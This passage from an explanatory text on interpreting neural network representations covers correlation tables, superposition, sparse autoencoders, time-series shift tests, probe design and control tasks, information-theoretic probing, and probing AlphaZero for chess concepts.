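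With very large samples, the p-value stops being informative. Rahman computed the correlations on a million samples and noted that every non-zero one had p < 0.001. With that many samples, a correlation of 0.0033 is enough to reach that threshold, so only the size of a correlation can separate the interesting cells from the rest.

The correlation in the strongest cell is biased upwards, because picking the maximum favours cells whose correlations are high by chance in this sample. In the example with 20 random quantities, the strongest correlation was 0.38, but the same cell would average zero on new inputs. Brain-imaging researchers have often made this mistake. Discover magazine described a survey by Vul and colleagues of 52 social neuroscience papers, 28 of which had selected the strongest correlations and then reported their size from the same data. To avoid this bias, researchers can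 choose the cells using half of the inputs and measure their correlations again on the other half.

### The choice of axes

Weak correlations with single coordinates don't show that a quantity is absent from a representation. Suppose a quantity is the sum of 64 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. Its correlation with each coordinate is 1/√64 = 0.125, so each accounts for less than 2% of its variance, too little to label any coordinate with the quantity's name. Yet a linear regression on all 64 coordinates would recover the quantity exactly, with an R² of 1.

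If we rotated the axes so that the first pointed along the sum, the same table would have a 1 in the first row and zeros in the other 63. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the original axes often have no special status. If we multiply a word embedding by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that follow, the coordinates change but the network behaves identically, so it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 12 of such a layer represents.

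Other layers do have special axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Many networks apply a function to each number in a layer separately, for example replacing negative values with zero. This treats the coordinates differently from other directions and makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with them. The word "neuron" normally refers only to coordinates of this kind.

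Even neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more quantities than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five quantities in two dimensions. When each quantity was zero 90% of the time, the network pointed their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. If the first quantity's direction lies along the first axis, that coordinate responds to the five quantities with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Assuming the quantities are independent and equally variable, the coordinate's correlation is only 0.63 with the first quantity and −0.51 with two of the others. No rotation could give each quantity its own axis, because there are five quantities and only two axes.

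AlphaEarth's coordinates are mixed in this way too. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) reports that the full embedding predicted a set of satellite measurements with a median held-out R² of 0.89, but it treats correlations with single coordinates as statistical associations, not as the coordinates' meanings. Several coordinates can also carry the same information. In *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026), researchers removed coordinates step by step and found that 2 to 12 of the 64 were enough to keep 98% of the original accuracy in recognising a type of land cover. The strongest correlation in a column may therefore be only slightly stronger than others, which a label based on it alone does not show.

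### Sparse features

One response is to look for better axes before computing the table, for example with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that converts each embedding into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. Because only a few entries, called features, can be nonzero at once, each tends to represent one recurring pattern.

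Benson and colleagues compared such sparse features with AlphaEarth's raw coordinates and principal components, using 20 groups of land types, such as water and cropland. They counted a coordinate as aligned with a group if pixels of a type in that group had a higher value than other pixels in at least 65% of paired comparisons, or a lower value in at least 65%. The median raw coordinate aligned with 12 groups and the median principal component with 9. Among the sparse features, 88% aligned with at most one group.

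The 88% is weaker evidence for sparse features than it seems, because most of those features aligned with no group at all, and only 8% aligned with exactly one. Benson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder whose reconstruction stage kept random, fixed directions, so it could not learn which patterns to look for. Even so, 89% of its features aligned with at most one group.

This happens because the features are so rarely active. If a feature is active on a share *a* of cropland pixels and nowhere else, it wins the comparison whenever it is active on the cropland pixel and ties otherwise. Its score is a + (1 − a)/2, which reaches 65% only when *a* is at least 30%. The average feature was active on just 1.6% of pixels, so most features could not align with anything broad, whatever they represented. The learned directions did reconstruct the embedding better than the random ones, leaving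 2.7% of its variance unexplained compared with 22%. But a count of clean labels is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The raw coordinates were also better detectors than the features. When Benson and colleagues picked the most specific aligned coordinate and feature for each group, the coordinates scored 0.84 on average and the features 0.75.

### Inputs that are not independent

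The calculations so far assume that the inputs are independent, but hourly weather readings, neighbouring fields and related species are not. For example, suppose a network embeds the calls of 40 songbird species and 10 parrot species. Any coordinate that differs between the two groups will correlate with any trait that differs between them, such as beak shape. The correlation may therefore reflect a single evolutionary split rather than 50 independent observations.

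For a time series in which each value depends mainly on the previous one, a standard approximation gives the number of independent observations that the data are worth:

n_eff = n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where *a* and *b* are the correlations between successive values in the two series. With 200 time steps and a = b = 0.95, n_eff is only about 10. An ordinary test on 200 points accepts any correlation above 0.14, and two unrelated series like these will exceed that about two times in three. If either series has no memory, *a* or *b* is zero and the problem disappears.

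The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926, after finding one between mortality and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten brain cells whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behaviour that also drifted. An ordinary test found a significant relationship between the two in all 1,000 simulations.

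Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed the same with real recordings. He compared the activity of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice with the price of cryptocurrencies at the time of each recording. Here are the shares of neurons that passed different tests at the 5% level:

| Test | Neurons that passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation test (Bitcoin) | 70.5% |
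| The same with a Bonferroni correction | 34.7% |
| Comparison with shuffled prices | 41.5% |
| Session permutation | 5.6% |
| Linear shift | 4.2% |

When Meijer replaced the prices with independent random numbers, the ordinary test found 4.9% of neurons significant, very close to the expected rate. Bonferroni correction failed because it adjusts for the number of tests, and here each test was itself flawed. Shuffling failed because it destroys the slow drift, and the same problem arises with successive positions from one chess game. A false-discovery-rate correction worked once the individual tests were sound, leaving 0.07% of neurons significant with session permutation and none with the linear shift.

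Testing on held-out data does not reliably solve the problem either. When Harris split the trials at random, predictions of the unrelated behaviour beat a simple guess in every simulation, because each test trial had training trials just before and after it. Holding out continuous blocks of trials still gave false positives in 92% of simulations of a smoothly varying behaviour.

### Shift and permutation tests

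The tests that worked all compare the real pairing with false pairings that keep the drift in both series. They differ in where the false pairings come from.

The linear shift test needs only one recording. Suppose a weather network produces an embedding every hour for 200 hours, and a researcher wants to know whether one coordinate tracks humidity. She sets aside 19 hours at each end and correlates the middle 162 hours of humidity with the coordinate over the same hours. Then she shifts the coordinate's window one hour at a time, up to 19 hours earlier and 19 hours later, and recomputes the correlation at each step. This gives 39 values, including the unshifted one. If the coordinate tracks humidity hour by hour, the unshifted correlation should be the strongest.

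*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), also by Harris, gives the exact rule. With N shifts in each direction, the test rejects independence at level α if the unshifted value is among the top α(N + 1). Here α(N + 1) is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the unshifted value must rank first. The rule guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5% if one of the series is stationary, meaning it has no built-in tendency to change from the start of a recording to the end. In Harris's simulations, the rate was below 3%, and the test still detected at least 89% of real relationships.

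Chess games are not stationary, since the number of pieces can only fall, so session permutation suits them better. A researcher could take the first 40 moves of five games, correlate a coordinate with mobility within each game, and add up the five correlations. The researcher would then recompute the total for every other way of matching the five games' coordinate values to their mobility scores. There are 120 pairings in all, so if the true one gives the highest total, the p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. A trend that all the games share cannot explain this result, because it would raise the totals for the false pairings just as much. A factor that varies between games still could, as Harris warns for recordings from different animals.

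The most reliable version works only if the experimenter generated one of the series at random. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes mice that see more stimuli on the left in some blocks of trials and more on the right in others. If the first block is a left one and the equipment loses track of a neuron after it, the neuron will seem to fire more in left blocks. To guard against this, experimenters can generate many new block sequences by the same random rule and check whether the real sequence fits the neuron's activity better than these do. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a large study of the mouse brain, used such "pseudo-sessions".

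A popular shortcut is to shift one series circularly, moving the values that fall off the end back to the beginning. This uses all the data but usually creates an artificial jump where the two ends meet. The jump makes the false pairings fit worse, so the real pairing looks better than it should. Harris found many more false positives with circular shifts than with linear ones.

People who study artificial networks have an easier option than most neuroscientists because they can often collect as many new inputs as they want. They can remove the dependence between chess positions from the same game by taking only one position from each of several thousand games.

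Independent samples are harder to get in geography, because there is only one Earth and nearby places tend to have similar values. Benson and colleagues measured the distance at which the correlation between two places' values falls to about 0.37. For the median AlphaEarth coordinate, it was 1,240 kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, or roughly five squares of that width. The distance comes from a worldwide sample, so it is only a crude guide to one country, but Rahman's million samples are clearly equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

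Rahman checked for this by predicting the variables in held-out blocks of two degrees by two degrees. The average R² was only 0.017 lower than with random splits, which suggests that the predictions are reliable for filling gaps in the map. But two degrees is about 220 kilometres from north to south, so most held-out blocks still had similar land nearby, and the check used all 64 coordinates together. The correlations were also very stable from year to year, but the grid was the same every year, so this is little evidence that they would hold in new places. A better test of the label for A57 would be whether the coordinate also tracks precipitation within Australia and within Brazil.

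### Retraining the network

A label could pass all these tests and still apply to only one trained copy of the network. Training usually starts from random weights, and a second run may distribute the same information differently across the network's coordinates. Sankaran (2021) studied this in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* with 10,000 simulated images of tissue. The simulation set the true properties of each image, including the number of cells, their sizes and how they clustered, so Sankaran could check the learned coordinates against them.

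He compared three ways of learning from the images. One network learned to predict a prognosis he had calculated from the true properties. Another learned to compress and reconstruct the images without labels. The third method used random patches of the images as untrained filters. He ran each method 20 times on resampled data and tabulated the correlations between learned coordinates and true properties.

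No table showed a one-to-one match between learned coordinates and true properties. The coordinates formed clusters, each of which correlated with several properties. In one run of the prognosis network, for example, a cluster correlated positively with the number of cells and negatively with the size of one cell type, the degree of mixing between types and the prognosis score. Many coordinates correlated with the number of cells, while some properties hardly correlated with any coordinate. Even the untrained filters correlated with cell number and size, so a strong correlation in such a table does not necessarily come from training.

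Same-numbered coordinates did not match between runs either. Sankaran therefore reduced each run's embeddings to a few dimensions and used Procrustes analysis to rotate them to fit one another as closely as possible. After this alignment, the runs often agreed well if the networks had enough training data, but the results were highly unstable when only 15% of the data was used for training. The untrained filters were the most stable and the prognosis network the least. A subspace, or set of directions taken together, tends to recur across runs, but a single coordinate's label is unlikely to carry over from one run to the next.

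In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem without retraining anything. Some researchers have claimed that a handful of neurons in a language model can be used to predict when it is about to give a false answer. The team searched for such neurons among the 348,160 in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, using a probe that sets most of its weights to zero. The probe selected between 4 and 10 neurons for each of three sets of questions. These neurons predicted false answers very accurately for biomedical questions, but only slightly better than chance for one of the general sets.

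But 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the probe had not selected. When they resampled the data and repeated the selection, the average overlap between lists ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. Overlap here is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, so two lists of eight that share five have an overlap of 5/11, or 0.45. A probe that spreads its weight over correlated neurons ranked quite different neurons at the top, with at most a quarter in common. The prediction was real, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary because the network contained many near-substitutes.

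## Predicting a quantity from the whole representation

A probe uses all the coordinates of an embedding together, so it can detect quantities that a table of single-coordinate correlations misses. It is the most sensitive of the three procedures but also the most likely to give false positives, because a model with enough adjustable weights can find a pattern in almost any data.

### Fitting a probe

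Fitting a probe changes only the probe's own weights, while the embeddings stay frozen. A linear probe predicts the quantity with a weighted sum of the coordinates:

ŷ = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the coordinates of one embedding, and fitting chooses b and the weights w. Ordinary regression picks the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. With many coordinates, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights:

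Ridge: minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

Lasso: minimise Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣ|w|

A larger λ penalizes large weights more heavily. Ridge and lasso behave differently when coordinates duplicate each other. Suppose two coordinates are identical and the prediction needs a total weight of 2. The ridge penalty is 1² + 1² = 2 if the weight is split evenly and 2² = 4 if it is all on one coordinate, so ridge splits it. The lasso penalty is 2 either way, so the split depends on small accidents in the data. Lasso also sets many weights to exactly zero, which gives a short list of coordinates, but that list can change when the researcher resamples the data, as the lists of "hallucination neurons" did. Both penalties depend on the sizes of the weights, so researchers first rescale the coordinates to have equal variance.

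Logistic regression is the usual choice for predicting categories. It computes one weighted sum per category, then converts the sums to probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Two categories with sums of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Fitting chooses the weights that make the probabilities of the correct categories as high as possible, usually with the same penalties.

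When inputs are too scarce for a separate held-out set, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the inputs into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, predict the quantity for the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted it for every part. In each round, they must choose λ using only the parts they fit on, because otherwise the held-out part is no longer an independent test of the probe.

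### Random numbers for 118 elements

An in-sample score can be badly misleading. Suppose a network gives each of the 118 chemical elements a 64-coordinate embedding, and a researcher assigns each element a random number. An unpenalised linear probe will "explain" more than half of the variance in these numbers.

Subtracting the mean leaves the random numbers free to vary in 117 independent directions. The probe can match the part of them that lies in the 64 directions its coordinates span. On average, a random vector has an equal share of its squared length in each direction, so the expected R² is 64/117, or about 0.55.

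On new elements, the same probe predicts less accurately than simply guessing the mean. If the researcher fits it on 94 elements, the expected in-sample R² rises to 64/93, or 0.69. If the coordinates follow bell-shaped distributions, the R² on the other 24 elements averages below −2, because the probe applies large, meaningless weights to new inputs. A strong ridge penalty would shrink the predictions towards the mean and bring R² back to about zero, which is the correct score.

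### Control tasks

A held-out score rules out this kind of overfitting, but a flexible probe can still score well by memorising something that recurs in the held-out data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied this problem in probes that predict parts of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could identify each word from its embedding and look up the tag, even if the network did not represent the difference between nouns and verbs.

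To measure this ability, they built a control task in which each distinct word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

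| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the random one. This doesn't prove that the large probe memorised the real tags, but memorisation is a much less plausible explanation for the linear probe's nearly identical score on them. The large probe also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe was combining separate clues into a category of its own.

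ELMo's first two layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

This also shows a weakness in the method. The control score depends on the embedding as well as the probe, because both affect how easily the probe can identify words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.5% on a random-tag task, about 20 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that the representation contributes nothing when the labels are random.

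Control tasks of this kind also need items that recur. Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can beat chance on them only for words that appeared in its training data. Each chemical element appears once, so a probe cannot use one element's random label to predict another's, and the control score will be near chance however flexible the probe is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control with the same limitation, shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task about odd and even counts, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This result rules out a flaw in the scoring but is not a strong test of memorisation.

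A better control targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an embedding from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Embeddings from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control gives every embedding at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among embeddings at the same position, so position can no longer separate successes from failures. The real probes beat the second control by 0.28 AUROC on average for one model and 0.26 for another.

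### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to adjust the size of their probes by hand to get a clear separation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the labels. The score is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover all the labels.

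In their "online" version, Alice sends the labels in blocks, the first without any help from the embeddings. She and the receiver then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it, so confident correct predictions make the message shorter.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values. Each of the first 100 takes 1 bit to encode. If the quantity is easy to read, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the next 100 and 0.95 for the last 800, so the total is 100 + 15 + 59 = 174 bits. If it is hard to read, the probabilities might be 0.5 and then 0.75, so the total is 100 + 100 + 332 = 532 bits. Both probes could be equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels, but the second would need far more examples to get there.

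Voita and Titov applied this to the same part-of-speech tags and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

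At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. Of ten probe designs tested at that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. Code length also gave a more stable comparison of layers 1 and 2, whose order by accuracy changed with the random seed.

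A second version of the method includes the probe's weights in the message Alice sends and counts their length, which encourages her to use a small probe. On layer 1, training cut the two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two versions agreed closely, so needing few examples and needing a small probe seem to be signs of the same regularity. Researchers still have to decide what kind of probe Alice and Bob may use, and a code length is meaningful only for that choice.

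### Present or easily read

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole project of restraining probes. If the question is how much information an embedding contains about a quantity, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the quantity T before seeing the embedding R, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Their difference is the mutual information between T and R. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a minimum for the mutual information. If T has two equally likely values, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average loss of 0.6 bits then shows that the embedding contains at least 0.4 bits about T, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows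 that it contains at least 0.7. The probe with the lower loss always gives the better estimate. On this view, we don't have to choose between saying that the representation encodes a quantity and saying that the probe has "just learned the task".

The argument has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues draw themselves. The network computes R from the input S alone, and the data-processing inequality then requires

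I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If every input gets a different embedding, one could in principle look up the input from the embedding, so the embedding contains as much information about any property of the input as the input itself does. BERT, the language model Pimentel and colleagues studied, almost certainly meets this condition, and in most cases a network with random weights would too. An ideal probe would therefore get the same score from the raw sentence as from BERT's embeddings of all its words, and we could learn nothing about training from that score. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing may not be well-founded until someone defines "ease of extraction".

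They also measured how much BERT's embeddings add beyond the identity of the word. For parts of speech, the embeddings yielded a higher estimate than word identity in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate was higher in every language, but by at most 12%. High accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, since a word's part of speech can mostly be predicted from the word alone.

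Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the inequality but not the conclusion drawn from it. An encrypted document contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. They therefore measure usable information, which is defined like mutual information except that predictions must come from a stated family of probes, such as linear ones.

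Suppose two coordinates are each 0 or 1 at random, and the quantity is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The coordinates determine the quantity completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. No weighted sum of them beats guessing, so the usable information for a logistic probe is 0 bits. If the next layer computes the quantity and stores it in a separate coordinate, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

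Usable information depends on the probe family, so the family is part of the claim. If a linear probe predicts mobility, then mobility can be estimated from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. Linear probes are a sensible default because most layers begin by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so the next layer could pick up a linearly readable quantity in one step, though it may not do so. If a linear probe fails, the quantity may still be encoded nonlinearly, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing.

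The right probe capacity depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether speech embeddings leak the speaker's identity should follow Pimentel and colleagues and use the strongest probe available, because an attacker would. A weak probe is more informative about how a network has organised its inputs.

### Centrality in graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as people and their friendships. Network scientists have defined many measures of a node's position. In *Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings*, Bonner, Kureshi and colleagues (2018) asked whether neural networks that embed nodes without labels rediscover these measures. They compared five methods on six graphs, including Facebook friendships, citations between physics papers and the wiring of part of a fly's brain.

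DeepWalk, one of the five, starts at a node and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour. It treats the resulting list of nodes like a sentence and trains each node's embedding to predict the nodes that appear near it in the list. Two variants of Node2Vec steer the walks to stay close to the start or move further away. SDNE compresses each node's list of links and then reconstructs it, and the Poincaré disk method places nodes in a curved two-dimensional space.

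The researchers tried to predict seven quantities. The simplest is degree, the number of links a node has. The others include the number of triangles it belongs to and its eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours also have high centrality:

x_v = (1/c) Σ x_u

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, and c is a constant for the whole graph. Only six of the seven are really different, because "degree centrality" is the degree divided by the number of nodes.

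These quantities have many small values and a few huge ones, and earlier attempts to predict such measures by linear regression had limited success. Bonner and colleagues therefore took logarithms and sorted the values into six bins. Their probes predict roughly a node's order of magnitude, so 300 links and 310 links will usually count as the same answer. Bonner and colleagues scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation and micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every node belongs to exactly one bin.

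These are the results of logistic regression on the Facebook graph, which has 4,039 nodes:

| Embedding and quantity | Micro-F1 | Compared with guessing the commonest bin |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, eigenvector centrality | 0.59 | 92% higher |
| DeepWalk, triangles | 0.34 | 12% higher |
| DeepWalk, degree | 0.34 | 12% higher |
| SDNE, eigenvector centrality | 0.30 | 3% lower |
| SDNE, triangles | 0.28 | 6% lower |
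| SDNE, degree | 0.28 | 5% lower |

The percentages are relative. Always guessing the most common bin would be right about 30% of the time, so DeepWalk's gain is 28 percentage points for eigenvector centrality and only 4 for degree. More flexible classifiers raised the best score for eigenvector centrality to 0.63 and hardly changed the others. When probes on the DeepWalk and Node2Vec embeddings put a node's eigenvector centrality in the wrong bin, that bin tended to be next to the correct one, which suggests that the embeddings contain graded information about eigenvector centrality.

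Eigenvector centrality is clearly decodable from DeepWalk's embeddings of this graph, but surprisingly, degree, the simplest quantity, is barely decodable. Bonner and colleagues suggest that the structure behind eigenvector centrality is useful for meeting the methods' training objectives. A more modest explanation is that a probe could identify a node's friendship group and predict that group's usual bin, much as a probe for parts of speech can identify the word. DeepWalk gives nearby nodes similar embeddings, and the formula above tends to give them similar centralities, so the members of one tight group may all have high values and those of another all low ones. Degree varies more within a group, so identifying the group would not be enough to predict it. A control task could test this explanation by giving each group a random bin. If a probe predicted those bins about as well, the result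 would mainly reflect where nodes are in the graph.

The study doesn't support the larger claim that decodable quantities help to explain why graph embeddings work so well, because it doesn't measure whether embeddings with more decodable centrality do better at anything else. The results for SDNE are evidence against the claim. Its embeddings predicted these quantities inconsistently and often poorly, yet Bonner and colleagues note that other studies had found it the best method for classifying nodes. They suggest that SDNE may need more careful tuning or may have learned new features of its own. If it did learn new features, a network can do well without rediscovering the measures that people chose. The study also doesn't show how well a probe could have predicted the quantities directly from the links, because its only baselines are guessing rules.

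### Correlated quantities

The group explanation is one case of a general problem. Suppose an embedding encodes a quantity A perfectly and contains nothing else about a quantity B, but A and B have a correlation of 0.9. If both have a variance of 1, then

B = 0.9A + e

where e is unrelated to A and has a variance of 0.19. A probe for B can read A, multiply it by 0.9 and reach an R² of 0.81. Held-out data will confirm the score, and a control task with random labels will raise no alarm, because the relation between A and B is real. The score is about the world as much as the network.

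A researcher who has measured A can test whether the embedding contains information about B beyond A by subtracting the part of B that A predicts and fitting the probe to the remainder, e. In this example, that gives an R² of zero. If the original probe had scored 0.90 instead of 0.81, it would have explained 0.09 of the 0.19 that A leaves unexplained, which would be good evidence that the embedding does contain such information.

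Conditional probing, the main proposal of Hewitt and colleagues, builds this into the probe. They fit one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the embedding together:

conditional score = score(baseline + embedding) − score(baseline)

Researchers more often score the embedding and the baseline separately and subtract the baseline's score from the embedding's, which can be very misleading. Suppose material balance accounts for 60% of the variance in mobility, and an embedding encodes only the other 40%. Separate probes score 0.6 for material and 0.4 for the embedding, so the difference is −0.2, which wrongly suggests that the embedding adds nothing. A probe given both scores 1.0, so the conditional score, the gain over material alone, is 0.4.

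Hewitt and colleagues returned to the question about ELMo's layers with this method, using word identity as the baseline. By simple subtraction, usable information about parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second. The conditional scores fell from 0.22 to 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers, part-of-speech information that doesn't come from the word also remained usable in deeper layers than simple subtraction suggested.

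The method controls only for quantities that the researcher has thought of and measured, and its corrections have their own errors. Braun (2026) found such an error in *Excess Separability* when trying to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe can usually separate suspect questions from fresh ones, but often because the two sets differ in topic or date. Braun subtracted an estimate of this effect and got a p-value of 0.0075 for one model. When Braun repeated the estimate with different random splits, it varied more than the test had allowed for, and the p-value rose to 0.0745.

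Even the wording of a probe's training examples can act as a correlated quantity. To measure whether a language model detects that it is being tested, some researchers subtract its average embedding for ordinary prompts from its average embedding for prompts that announce a test, and use the difference as a probe direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) presents the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording. Three combinations differed only in the wording of the ordinary prompts, yet the correlation between model size and probe score across four models ranged from −0.82 to 0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends mostly held when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the test items. Directions from the same wording were almost identical (a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction), while those from different wordings had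 an average cosine of 0.37. A direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

### Reversing the regression

Probe scores for different quantities are hard to compare. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), probes on the speech network wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer and averaged over classes. The higher score doesn't mean the speaker is more important to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, and a probe can succeed by using a tiny part of the embedding.

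Shen and colleagues therefore reverse the regression, using an encoding probe that predicts the embedding from the known quantities. They fit the probe with ridge regression and test it on held-out data. Its score is the unexplained variance, 1 − R², averaged over the embedding's coordinates and weighted by each coordinate's variance. To find out what one quantity contributes, they remove it, refit the probe and measure how much the unexplained variance rises.

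This method handles correlated quantities well when all of them are on the list. Suppose an embedding coordinate equals A in the earlier example. With A and B as inputs, the probe explains all the variance. Removing B changes nothing, but removing A raises the unexplained variance to 0.19, because B alone explains only 81%. Both quantities could be decoded with an ordinary probe, but this method shows that only A contributes something the other doesn't.

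The researchers described about 230,000 short frames of recorded speech by their acoustics, speech sounds, speaker, grammar and words. In the standard wav2vec2 and in a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing the speech sounds from this description reduced the explained variance more than removing the speaker did, the opposite of what one might expect from the accuracies. In a version trained further to identify speakers, nearly all of the variance in the top layers went unexplained without the speaker labels. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline rate.

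They also tested whether networks encode grammar or only words that tend to have certain grammatical roles. In both wav2vec2 and BERT, removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance even when the word features were kept. Removing the word features raised it more. Grammar therefore contributed something beyond what the study's fixed word vectors could capture.

An encoding probe can also show how much of a representation the known quantities leave unexplained, as in the comparison of AlphaEarth's coordinates with elevation and land cover. Ordinary probes can't show this, however many succeed. But unexplained variance gives little weight to directions in which the embeddings vary little, even though the network may depend on them. Measuring variance also favours quantities described by many numbers. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word features from 100 numbers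 to 25, the features kept about 57% of their contribution, and with 10 numbers they kept about 29%. The researchers therefore trusted comparisons of the same features across networks more than rankings of different features within one network.

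## Networks that learn board games

Board games suit these methods well because a program can compute a hand-crafted quantity for as many positions as researchers want, and chess players and programmers have already defined many such quantities. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for well over a hundred of these quantities, at every layer and at many stages of training.

### Probing AlphaZero

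AlphaZero starts with random weights, so its first games are nearly random. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to suggest moves and evaluate the resulting positions. The move it picks after this search is usually a little better than the network's first suggestion, so it gives the network a better target to train on. Every 1,000 training steps, the updated network replaces the one used to play the games.

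McGrath and colleagues took the positions for the probes from 100,000 games in an archive of human chess. They used the same positions for every version of the network, so a change in a probe's score could only come from a change in the embeddings.

Some of the quantities came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation adds up separate scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and so on. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves. Most of these are more specific, such as whether a side has both its bishops, whether a pawn is pinned to its king, or whether rooks of both colours contest an open file.

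The researchers fitted a separate linear probe with a lasso penalty for each quantity, layer and saved version of the network. For yes-or-no quantities, they balanced the yes and no examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1, which turns 90% accuracy into 0.8. They plotted each quantity's scores on a grid of layers against training steps, which they called a what-when-where plot.

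Two edges of the grid serve as controls. Layer 0 is the raw input, and McGrath and colleagues note in the 2022 version of the paper that step 0 is a network with random weights. Their third control used random numbers as the target and scored zero everywhere. It is the weakest control because random labels test little when no position recurs.

### What appeared, when and where

| Quantity | Where and when a probe could predict it |
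|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very poorly early in training; R² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Being in check; being able to capture the enemy queen | Increasingly well over the first layers of the trained network |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Increasingly well through the whole network |
| Threats; material imbalance | Best in an early layer of well-trained networks, then much worse in later layers |
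| Number of pieces each side has | Everywhere, including the raw input |
| Some pawn quantities | Poorly or not at all, at any layer or stage |

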